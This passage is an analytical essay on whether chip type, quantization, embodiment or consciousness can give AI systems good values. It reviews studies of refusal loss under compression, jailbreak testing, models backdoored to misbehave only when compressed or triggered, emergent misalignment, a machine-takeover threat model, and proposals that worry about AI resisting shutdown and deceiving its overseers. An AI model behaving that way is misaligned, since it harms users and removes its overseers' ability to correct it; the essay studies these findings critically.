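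In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many numbers, and a digital computer with finite memory helped to find the proof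 and then checked it. This counts against the Plough essay's claim that computers, unlike people, do not take the infinite into account when they do mathematics.

The essayist could answer that Claude only simulated mathematics. Ross compares a calculating machine to a flight simulator, which can train pilots without leaving the ground. The comparison doesn't work for proofs. A simulated flight to Paris takes nobody there, but a proof establishes its conclusion whatever produced it, so mathematicians now have the theorem even if Claude understood nothing.

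There is also a middle position between understanding and merely getting answers right. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, distinguishes memorising from what the paper calls knowing. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries, and one for numbers up to 100 has 10,000, so a system that memorises must grow with the number of answers. A short multiplication program stays the same length however large the numbers become, although it needs more working memory. Choi applies this to the Chinese room, where people can ask infinitely many arithmetic questions in Chinese. A finite rulebook that answers them all must therefore contain general methods and not just a list of replies.

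Choi concludes that syntax is sufficient for meaning wherever correctness can be specified. Searle would probably reject that conclusion, because it defines meaning in terms of correct outputs, which the person in the room produces without understanding. The distinction between memorising answers and having a general method is still useful for judging performance, because only a system with a general method can succeed on new questions, whether or not it understands what it is doing.

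## What changes when a model moves to another chip, and when its weights change

The theories of meaning discussed above don't depend on the kind of chip, but someone proposing new hardware may answer that in practice AI systems behave differently on different machines. Engineers can test this with two experiments, one that runs a model's weights on another kind of chip and one that changes the weights but keeps the chip.

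| | If the behaviour stays the same | If the behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new chip | It did not depend on the old chip | Something about the new chip matters, and emulating its arithmetic on the old one can help show what |
| Same chip, new weights | This change of weights did not affect it | The chip alone does not determine it |

If a certain chip made a system ethical, the system should lose its ethics when its weights move to another chip, and keep them when someone retrains it on the same chip. Both experiments need a baseline, because a language model often answers the same question differently on the same machine, and a single changed answer therefore proves little.

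### Why the same weights give different answers

Much of this variation is deliberate, because developers usually let a model choose at random among likely tokens. But answers can vary even when the model always picks the most probable token, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant figures. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078, so a value between the two rounds down to 1 if it is below about 1.0039 and up to 1.0078 if it is above. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, but adding either of them to 1 first gives a total of 1.

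| Order | After the first addition | After the second | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 + 0.0027, then add 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043 | 1.0078 |
| 0.0016 + 1, then add 0.0027 | 1.0016, stored as 1 | 1.0027 | 1 |

In a 32-bit format, the two orders agree. A model with several billion weights performs billions of additions for each token, and the software may order them differently on different chips, or even on the same chip. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the fastest way to split up a long sum depends on the size of the batch, so the answer one person receives can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason identical requests can get different answers. The lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same numbers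 each time. This is evidence against the explanation that engineers, including Yuan and colleagues, had often given, which is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

These differences are tiny and usually don't affect the text, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, and the answer continued with "know". In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, and the answer continued with "have". The model calculates each later token from the text so far, so after this word the two runs had different inputs.

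Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

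The effect on accuracy can be larger. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation across the set-ups of about 9 percentage points, or fewer than three problems, in bfloat16, and zero in the 32-bit format. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

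*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that fixing the order of operations on one type of GPU does not make its results match those from another type. It also mentions Hawkeye, which reproduces results bit for bit but runs about ten times slower. So the chip does influence which words a model writes, through rounding that another machine can reproduce if speed doesn't matter. None of this suggests that one type of GPU tends to produce kinder or crueller answers.

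### Claude on three families of chips

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. This amounts to a very large version of the first experiment, though the company did not set it up as one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying it has "strict equivalence standards" for its models on the three platforms.

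In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults. One was a routing error, unrelated to the type of chip, that sent some requests to servers configured for much longer documents. In the worst hour, it affected 16 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4.

The other two faults occurred on TPUs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a configuration error that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors in code. The third fault involved the compiler, which translates the model's software into instructions for the chip. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so the most likely token could differ between steps. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens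 also sometimes returned the wrong ones, and the most likely token could be left out. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits.

The platform affected Claude's output, and engineers fixed the faults by changing software on the same chips. The symptoms were damaged text and poorer answers, with no sign of new aims. But Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed a deterioration that users noticed, so they might also have missed a small change in how Claude weighed a moral question. The postmortem does not report results by chip for refusals or other morally relevant choices.

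### Analog arrays

Moving a model to an analog chip is a bigger change. In a typical design, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage representing an input produces a current proportional to the input times the weight, and the currents from many cells add up along a shared wire. A converter then turns the total into a digital number. This saves the energy that ordinary chips use to move weights in and out of memory, but the stored weights drift and the converters have limited precision.

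Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated such arrays with converters of six effective bits. One day after the weights were loaded onto the simulated chip, the average benchmark score of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, had fallen from 74.4 to 27.0 percent. This drop alone does not show that the model's abilities depend on digital hardware.

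Karfakis and Gupta then changed how the numbers were represented on the array, without retraining the model or changing the function it was meant to compute. In a simplified example of one of their methods, two outputs are 8 and 0, and the converter reads anything above 6 as 6. If the array instead produces the sum and the difference of the two outputs, each divided by √2, both come to about 5.7, which the converter can read. A digital circuit then reverses the step and recovers 8 and 0. Changes of this kind brought Phi-4's score back to 72.2 percent, which shows that most of the loss had come from a poor match between the encoding and the device.

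In *Analog Foundation Models*, IBM researchers (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) instead trained two small language models to tolerate analog noise. The models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights, and could also run on low-precision digital chips. This is good engineering, but it would be a poor version of the first experiment because both the weights and the hardware changed. If the adapted model had become more or less honest, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

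Hardware noise causes the same trouble as rounding, on a larger scale. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated its effects using measurements of real silicon. In *Beyond Autoregression*, they report that models which write one token at a time are especially vulnerable, because they can't take back a wrong token and later ones build on it. They recommend diffusion language models, which fill in and revise a whole passage over several rounds. Allowing more rounds narrowed the gap between noisy and clean hardware.

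In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) simulated unreliable digital chips that randomly drop small blocks of weights from each calculation, and tested models with up to about a billion weights. As the fault rate rose, models trained without faults spread their predictions over more tokens, and their ranking of tokens by probability became scrambled. The performance of models trained with faults barely fell until the fault rate exceeded the one used in training.

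Enough noise would weaken a system's values, because the system would steer less reliably towards any outcome. But these results give no reason to expect noise to replace those values with a coherent new set.

### Light, spikes and three-valued weights

There is less evidence for photonic chips, which calculate with light. In 2025, engineers at Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that their photonic processor could run existing neural networks, including the early language model BERT, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips. BERT analyses text and doesn't hold conversations, so the result is only weak evidence of how a chatbot would behave.

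Spiking systems imitate the brief electrical pulses of nerve cells. In *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026) placed a network of model neurons and astrocytes (another type of brain cell) in front of ordinary image classifiers. The best combination recognised more than 95 percent of handwritten digits at noise levels where an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to about 43 percent. The added network changes the computation, because it processes the image before the classifier receives it. To credit spiking hardware with the improvement, someone would have to run the same combination on a spiking chip and an ordinary chip, and see the improvement only on the spiking chip. Spiking language models also exist, but SpikingBrain, which Chinese researchers released in 2025, was trained on GPUs.

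Three-valued weights don't need a special chip either. BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which Microsoft researchers released in 2025, has about two billion weights, nearly all of which are −1, 0 or 1. The "1.58" in its name is the number of bits in a trit. It runs on ordinary binary processors and scores about as well on common benchmarks as conventional models of its size. A zero weight means that an input has no effect on a particular sum, not that the model is uncertain. As in any other language model, uncertainty is represented in the probabilities assigned to different tokens.

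### Low precision and refusals

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies, with each weight rounded to one of sixteen values so that it fits in 4 bits. Rounding changes the weights, so it belongs to the second experiment, and it can affect safety. People often treat it as a hardware matter because its purpose is to fit the model on a smaller device.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and recorded whether the model continued it. Over 562 requests, an automated judge found harmful content in 18.0 percent of replies from the original Qwen2.5-3B and 24.2 percent from the 4-bit copy. Kaya's own labels of a sample gave an increase of 19 percentage points instead of 6, with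 a wide margin of error. In a second test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original, with 34.8 percent of the prompts compared with 45.0 percent. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

Copies with 8-bit weights were the baseline. In the first test, most of their replies were worded differently from the originals, and the judge's verdict changed for 3 to 10 percent of requests. But about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, so the overall rates hardly moved. The shifts with 4-bit weights were therefore larger than the usual variation.

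Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Six random errors as large as the real rounding error moved each model by varying amounts, averaging close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the direction of the estimated shift, and doubling the errors made the shift larger. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, and 4-bit models are not, as a general rule, more or less willing to do harm.

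In another control, which amounts to an emulation test, Kaya stored the 4-bit copy's rounded weights in the original 16-bit format. Both shifts remained, at +4.8 and −10.7 points, so they depended on the weights' values, and the number of bits used to store each weight made little difference.

The compressed Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, although this comparison was exploratory. The model seems to have become more sensitive to the style of a request without getting better at recognising harm, so it would be wrong to call it safer.

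Larger losses have occurred in other compressed models. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format, using models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality stayed the same or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Q4_K_M, another common method, produced none, and Kaya found that it shifted neither of the two models tested with it. A developer who checks only the text quality of a compressed model could easily release one that has lost most of its refusals.

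Low precision can affect refusals even when the weights stay the same. As a language model processes and generates text, it stores intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how often models refused 320 harmful requests when the numbers in this memory were stored with fewer bits.

| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
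|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Refusal rates barely changed at 8 bits but collapsed at 2 bits. It is unclear from the rates alone whether the models became willing to help or were too damaged to recognise what the request was for. Even so, the results support a sound argument from hardware to safety. If a device only has enough memory to keep 2 bits per number, the model loses information about the conversation and refuses fewer harmful requests. Each step can be tested, and the same collapse would occur on an ordinary computer that rounded the same numbers in the same way.

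### Harmful aims from 6,000 examples of code

The clearest results from the second experiment come from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a surprising case, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. None of the examples concerned politics, morality or the future of humanity.

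The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. In some it recommended that AI enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. Neither the original GPT-4o nor a version fine-tuned on secure code gave any misaligned answers to these questions.

In another control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The code was the same in both sets, so the difference that mattered in training was in what the examples meant. In the first set the assistant was deceiving the user, and in the second it was doing what the user wanted.

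The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. About half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. Neither the weights nor the chip changed between the two cases.

Betley and colleagues could not choose which chips OpenAI used for GPT-4o, so they did not strictly hold the hardware constant. Hardware differences are very unlikely to explain the results, because the controls ran through the same service. The team also found the effect, at a lower rate, in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

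Later work made the effect stronger and showed that it could be largely reversed. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters in the training text became more active in misaligned models. They largely restored normal behaviour by training the models further on a few hundred harmless examples.

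These studies mostly measured what the models wrote about their aims, which is weaker evidence of values than a long series of actions would be. A model that praises tyranny in a fifth of its answers is not reliably pursuing it. But anyone who promises ethical behaviour from hardware still has to explain these results, because whatever property of the chip is supposed to keep a model ethical was presumably there before and after the fine-tuning and didn't prevent the change.

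### Whether hardware differences can reach a model's values

Most differences between chips look like noise, but such differences could produce a consistent change in at least three ways. First, a particular set of rounding errors can happen to push refusals in one direction, as Kaya measured. Second, someone can cause the change deliberately. Kaya and Kadadekar both cite work by Kazuki Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once compressed. Testing only the full-precision version would miss this.

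The third occurs during training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives scores for them, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to adjust the weights, and the two round numbers differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through unless the developers corrected for this mismatch. When both programs gave identical numbers, training ran smoothly. A difference in arithmetic can therefore change the weights, and the change remains when the model moves to another machine. The lab measured scores on mathematics problems, so it is unknown whether such a difference has ever changed a model's values.

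In all three cases, the hardware affects the model through numbers that an ordinary computer could reproduce. None of these cases is a reason to think that a particular material or number of voltage levels makes a model more likely to have good values.

The largest gap in the evidence is that researchers have not reported how a frontier-size model's values change when it runs on an analog chip. The analog studies above used much smaller models and mostly measured accuracy. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, fine-tuned Llama models of 1 and 8 billion weights under analog noise and measured how well they predicted new text. Such measures can miss a change in refusals. When Kaya applied only half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's ability to predict text was almost unchanged, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts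 fell by 5.8 points.

Kaya's random errors averaged close to zero, but single ones moved Llama's compliance by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points. An analog chip stores each weight with its own small error, so two chips of the same design, loaded with the same model, might refuse somewhat different requests. If so, a manufacturer would need to test individual chips as well as the design.

A direct test would combine the two experiments. Researchers could run an open model and a copy with emergent misalignment on both a digital and an analog chip, and ask all four combinations the same questions many times. If the values depend on the weights, the misaligned copy should give harmful answers on both chips and the original on neither. If the analog chip made the misaligned copy behave well without harming its other abilities, that would be the first real evidence for the kind of claim hardware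 proposals make. Researchers could then emulate the chip's errors on a digital machine to see whether the improvement remained.

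## Do bodies, physical needs or consciousness give a machine its values?

People who propose ternary or analog chips rarely explain how a chip's physical properties would make a system behave better. Some writers do offer such an explanation, based on what a machine needs to keep running, whether it can be damaged or die, or whether it is conscious. These arguments deserve more attention than arguments about voltage levels because each includes a proposed mechanism that connects matter to values.

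### Substrate-needs convergence

People need air, water and moderate temperatures. Computer hardware tolerates a much wider range of conditions, and making it takes heat and chemicals that would kill us. According to the theory of substrate-needs convergence, this difference would eventually destroy the biosphere if machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without human help. Forrest Landry developed the theory, and Remmelt Ellen has written several explanations of it. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that nobody can build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life, so the only safe course is not to build one.

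Petillo, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, breaks the argument into nine steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. No system can fully sense, predict or control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it didn't foresee.
3. Because of those effects, some of its parts will spread more than anyone intended.
4. Selection favours the parts that spread.
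5. Holding the machinery to its original goals would take more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that promote their own continuation therefore gradually replace the rest.
7. Silicon machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machines eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever values they started with.

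None of this requires a machine to plan the outcome. In *the convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen compares the process to infection with the parasite toxoplasma. An infected rat loses its fear of the smell of cats, a cat eats the rat, and the parasite reaches its next host. The rat's far greater intelligence doesn't protect it. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among machine parts would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem. This would be much faster than biological evolution because machines could reuse existing code, copy it quickly and build new hardware within days or months.

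In this argument, the material matters because factories have to make and repair it, whether the chips are binary, ternary or analog. The argument therefore doesn't confuse the physical substrate with what it represents. Emulation wouldn't remove the problem, since the emulated machine would still run on hardware with the same needs.

### Whether alignment could hold against selection

Readers who commented on Petillo's post identified step 5 as the crux. One objected that engineers already run complicated systems with low failure rates, and that a superintelligent AI could stay well within its limits and spend some of its resources on backups, so that small errors cancel out before they build up. Defenders of the theory replied that backups work in aviation because the software isn't constantly rewriting itself, whereas a learning system changes in ways its safeguards weren't designed for.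 Ellen adds that error correction has a perverse effect, because it removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the undetectable ones to spread.

A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose the number of ordinary parts stays constant, while a growth-prone variant produces 110 parts for every 100 in each production cycle. Inspections then remove a fraction *d* of the variant. Its numbers change each cycle by a factor of

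1.1 × (1 − *d*).

The variant shrinks if inspections catch more than about 9 percent of it. Inspections therefore don't have to catch everything, as long as they remove variants faster than they spread. But if another variant is harder to detect and inspections catch only 5 percent of it, its numbers grow by 4.5 percent a cycle. If it starts at one part in a million, it will equal the ordinary parts after about 314 cycles.

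Steps 1 and 2 show only that control is incomplete. Step 5 also requires that variants keep arising that spread faster than inspections can remove them, whatever the system does to prevent this. That might be true, but Petillo says a proof is beyond the scope of the post, which aims only to show that the theory is plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, the reply was a long explanation of why the reasoning is hard to convey. Neither the post nor the reply gives enough support for a claim of impossibility.

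Petillo supports step 5 by distinguishing two kinds of system. In a gas, the random motions of molecules average out, so its pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors grow until prediction fails. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't foresee the effects of its actions. But control doesn't always require prediction. Nobody can forecast next month's weather, yet a thermostat can keep a room near 20 degrees because it corrects the temperature after it drifts.

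The post also compares runaway parts to cancer, and biology gives some support to both sides. A blue whale has more than a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, so a larger system need not be harder to control. But whales evolved good defences because those with weaker ones left fewer offspring, and a single worldwide machine would have no such line of ancestors.

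Step 7 is weaker than Petillo suggests. Chip factories can already use lethal chemicals in districts where people live because they keep the chemicals inside. Incompatible needs lead to disaster only if the machines expand without limit, which steps 4 to 6 are supposed to establish. Petillo's best point is that people who damage the environment also damage themselves, which gives them a reason to stop, and self-sufficient machines would have no such reason built in.

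The theory raises a fair question about how any self-reproducing machines would stay within limits for centuries, but it doesn't help anyone choose between chips. Someone who accepts it should oppose all such machines, including those with "ethical" hardware.

### Making a machine vulnerable

Living things keep their temperature, energy and other internal conditions within the limits they need to survive, which biologists call homeostasis. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose building machines on the same principle. They argue that an intelligent agent needs self-preservation as a goal of its own. They draw on soft robotics, which uses flexible materials that are more like living tissue than metal. Such a machine might acquire something like feelings, which would give it a reason to care about what it does.

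In *Science Robotics* in 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, warned that an AI that only recognises and imitates emotions could behave like a sociopath. They called for machines that are themselves vulnerable. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

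The comparison with sociopaths also shows a gap in the argument. Human sociopaths have bodies and, as Crable notes, fear consequences for themselves, but their own vulnerability hasn't made them care about other people.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's vulnerability by how much changes to its sensors, its means of acting or its way of choosing reduce its future options. It defines an agent as mortal if the agent can enter a state that it cannot escape through any action and from which nobody will reset it. To avoid such states, the agent should preserve its "empowerment", roughly the range of outcomes that its actions can produce. An agent that can reliably bring about any of four outcomes has two bits of empowerment, because log<sub>2</sub>(4) = 2. A dead agent has zero, because every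 action leads to the same result.

In this account, an agent cares for others because its long-term options depend on them, which gives it a reason to keep them alive and able to act. It may also start to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. But the reason to keep others alive lasts only as long as the dependence. An AI that could repair itself and run its own power stations would have little need of people, so this kind of care would protect us less as the AI became more powerful.

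### Hunger in a simulation

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests whether agents that maintain themselves learn to help each other. The simplest experiment imitates a study in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has access to food, and the other, the Partner, does not. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low energy unless it receives food. The Possessor can either eat, which restores its own energy, or pass food, which restores the Partner's.

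The Possessor learns by trial and error to reduce its "drive", a number that is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when its energy is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions.

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts towards its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, keeping both fed |
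| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Keeps both fed, passing food more selectively |

In the last two versions, the Possessor's drive is

*D* = *D*<sub>Possessor</sub> + 0.5 × *D*<sub>Partner</sub>.

Suppose the Possessor is well fed and the Partner is hungry. Without the second term, the Possessor gains nothing by passing food and runs a 10 percent risk of going hungry, an expected loss of about 0.29. With the second term, feeding the Partner reduces *D* by about 1.47, so the Possessor gains about 1.18 on average at that step by passing food.

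The pattern was the same in two larger environments where the agents had to move around. In one, an agent whose energy fell too low couldn't move until its partner fed it. Each agent could therefore need the other, but they learned to help only when their drives were coupled. This counts against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough to make agents help each other, but the experiment tested the argument from dependence only weakly. The reward at each step was the reduction in drive, so a well-fed agent lost almost nothing if its partner's death ended the run. A stronger test would reward long survival directly.

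The equation also suggests that vulnerability isn't necessary for helping. If a programmer deleted the Possessor's own drive, the agent would have no needs of its own but would still have every reason to pass food. Whether the agent helps or harms its Partner depends on the 0.5, which somebody chose. Changing it to −0.5 would leave the agent just as vulnerable but make it benefit from its Partner's hunger.

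These agents ran in ordinary software, with no soft robot or physical body at risk. If a system's values are the outcomes it steers towards, these agents had very simple values, which came from how the program was organised. Damasio's approach, as Crable describes it, may not need special materials either, because programmers would give an AI internal variables that represent its "health", and undesirable actions would disturb them.

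Applying the coupling to people would be harder. In one experiment, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from a five-number outward expression, using what it had learned about its own expressions. In one environment, the pair survived for an average of 2,147 steps with coupling and about 350 without. The Possessor could make this inference because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same way of expressing hunger, but an AI and a person share no such physiology. For a system that learned to reduce apparent distress, changing how people look might also be easier than changing how they feel.

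Self-preservation is another difficulty, because shutdown would threaten the machine. Crable raises the concern that an AI facing shutdown might learn to evade detection. In Yoshida and Man's equation, the agent's own hunger counts twice as much as its partner's. A designer who makes a machine vulnerable would have to show that its concern for itself won't outweigh its concern for us when its survival conflicts with ours.

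### Whether a simulated agent has anything at stake

Someone who thinks the material matters could object that the simulated agents were never in danger. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts simulations with dusty plasma, a cloud of charged grains in ionised gas. An operator can pause a simulation of this plasma indefinitely, but the helical structures that the real grains can form disperse as soon as the flow of energy stops. Christov-Moore co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 framework, in which even conventional simulated agents have a degree of embodiment.

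This properly answers the emulation test by naming the physical property that an emulation lacks, but that property has no clear connection to values. An agent that fed its partner before a pause will still feed it afterwards. The plasmas meet the paper's physical conditions for minimal autonomy but have no cognition, so physical precariousness isn't enough to give a system values. Hinrichs and colleagues present the conditions as necessary for life and consciousness and do not claim that they lead to care.

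### IMCA+ and its moral hardware

A third group of proposals relies on consciousness. *Intrinsic Moral Consciousness Architecture-Plus (IMCA+)* (Zarov and the ASTRA research team, 2025), a paper from an independent group, argues that existing safety methods fail because an advanced AI could remove them. It also rejects shutdown switches, arguing that a system that wants to survive will deceive anyone who can turn it off. It instead proposes embedding eighteen "moral invariants" in digital and neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware, possibly using memory that engineers can write only once. The design binds these rules to the system's consciousness, so that removing them would make the whole system collapse.

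The idea has some appeal because an AI that could not delete its moral rules without destroying itself would have a reason to leave them alone. The argument for this design has at least six steps, and ASTRA acknowledges that several are weak.

| Step | Support in ASTRA's announcement |
|---|---|
| Artificial hardware can be conscious | An assumption; ASTRA says the framework fails if it is false |
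| Engineers can measure consciousness | Unvalidated; the exact measure is impractical to compute, so the design uses substitutes |
| Consciousness needs an integrated structure and affects what the system does | ASTRA lists both claims for urgent testing |
| Removing the moral rules makes the system collapse | ASTRA asks reviewers whether the binding would hold |
| A conscious system with these rules will act morally | No argument |
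| The rules have the right content and will keep it | No argument |

The fifth step is doubtful because many conscious people are cruel. A defender of ASTRA could reply that the moral rules make the system safe and consciousness only holds them in place. But the defender would then need to explain what an unconscious system with the same irremovable rules would lack. If the conscious and unconscious systems would behave alike, consciousness contributes nothing to safety.

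ASTRA first argued that conscious beings will resist death. In a correction posted under the announcement, it said that survival drives come from optimisation, so an AI without consciousness might resist shutdown too. If consciousness isn't needed to explain self-preservation, ASTRA needs a separate reason to think consciousness would produce moral behaviour.

The sixth step confuses storing a rule permanently with getting the rule right. If the rule is badly worded, write-once memory prevents anyone from correcting it. The meaning of a fixed pattern of bits can also change when the system around it changes. Suppose a chip permanently stores the instruction "block any action that activates unit 4,012", and at first that unit responds to plans that would injure people. Further training could make the unit respond to swear words instead. The unchanged instruction would then block swearing and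 allow plans that would injure people. The designers could prevent this by freezing the rest of the network, but then the system could no longer learn.

The November 2025 version of IMCA+ is more than 55,000 words long and includes 2,094 lines of Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. Such a proof can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that hardware is conscious or that a rule expresses what people value. The announcement therefore describes IMCA+'s security bounds as targets that depend on empirical validation.

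Giving up the shutdown switch makes these gaps more serious. ASTRA estimates that its detectors would miss 0.3 percent of deceptions, a theoretical figure it considers far too high. If each attempt independently had that chance of going undetected, an AI would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 231 attempts. ASTRA also says an accelerated test of its consciousness measure over 3 to 12 months would give only 40 to 60 percent confidence. If the measure proved wrong after deployment, operators would have no authority to turn the system off.

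### Whether consciousness depends on the substrate

The first step of IMCA+ concerns a long-running dispute about whether a machine could be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that machine. The main views differ on what consciousness requires.

| View | What consciousness requires | Could a program on an ordinary digital chip be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | The right computational organisation | Usually yes, in principle |
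| Integrated information theory | A physical structure whose parts affect one another strongly as a whole | Hardly, but a differently wired chip might be |
| Biological naturalism | Probably the processes of a living body | Probably not |
| Biological computationalism | Computation of the kind that brains perform | Not on today's chips, but other hardware might allow it |
| Biological idealism | A living body that produces and maintains itself | No |

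A thought experiment by Chalmers is one argument for functionalism. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience depended on biological material, it would fade or disappear during the process, while the person went on sincerely describing vivid colours and pains. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that experience depends on organisation. An opponent can reply that no chip could fully replace a neuron, or that experience would fade, however strange that seems.

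According to integrated information theory, consciousness lies in a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, so two machines could run the same program and only one of them be conscious. Anil Seth's biological naturalism links consciousness to metabolism and the precariousness of life. In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru set out biological computationalism, the view that brains do compute, but that their computation mixes continuous and discrete processes and cannot be separated from the brain's chemistry and energy use.

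Of the work discussed here, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reject machine consciousness most firmly. They say people may unplug an AI that begs to stay on, and they call the idea that consciousness is independent of its substrate a category error. On their view, a conscious subject is a living process that continually makes its own parts and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, not an output that a system produces. An AI runs on parts that others made, and people decide where one AI system ends and another begins.

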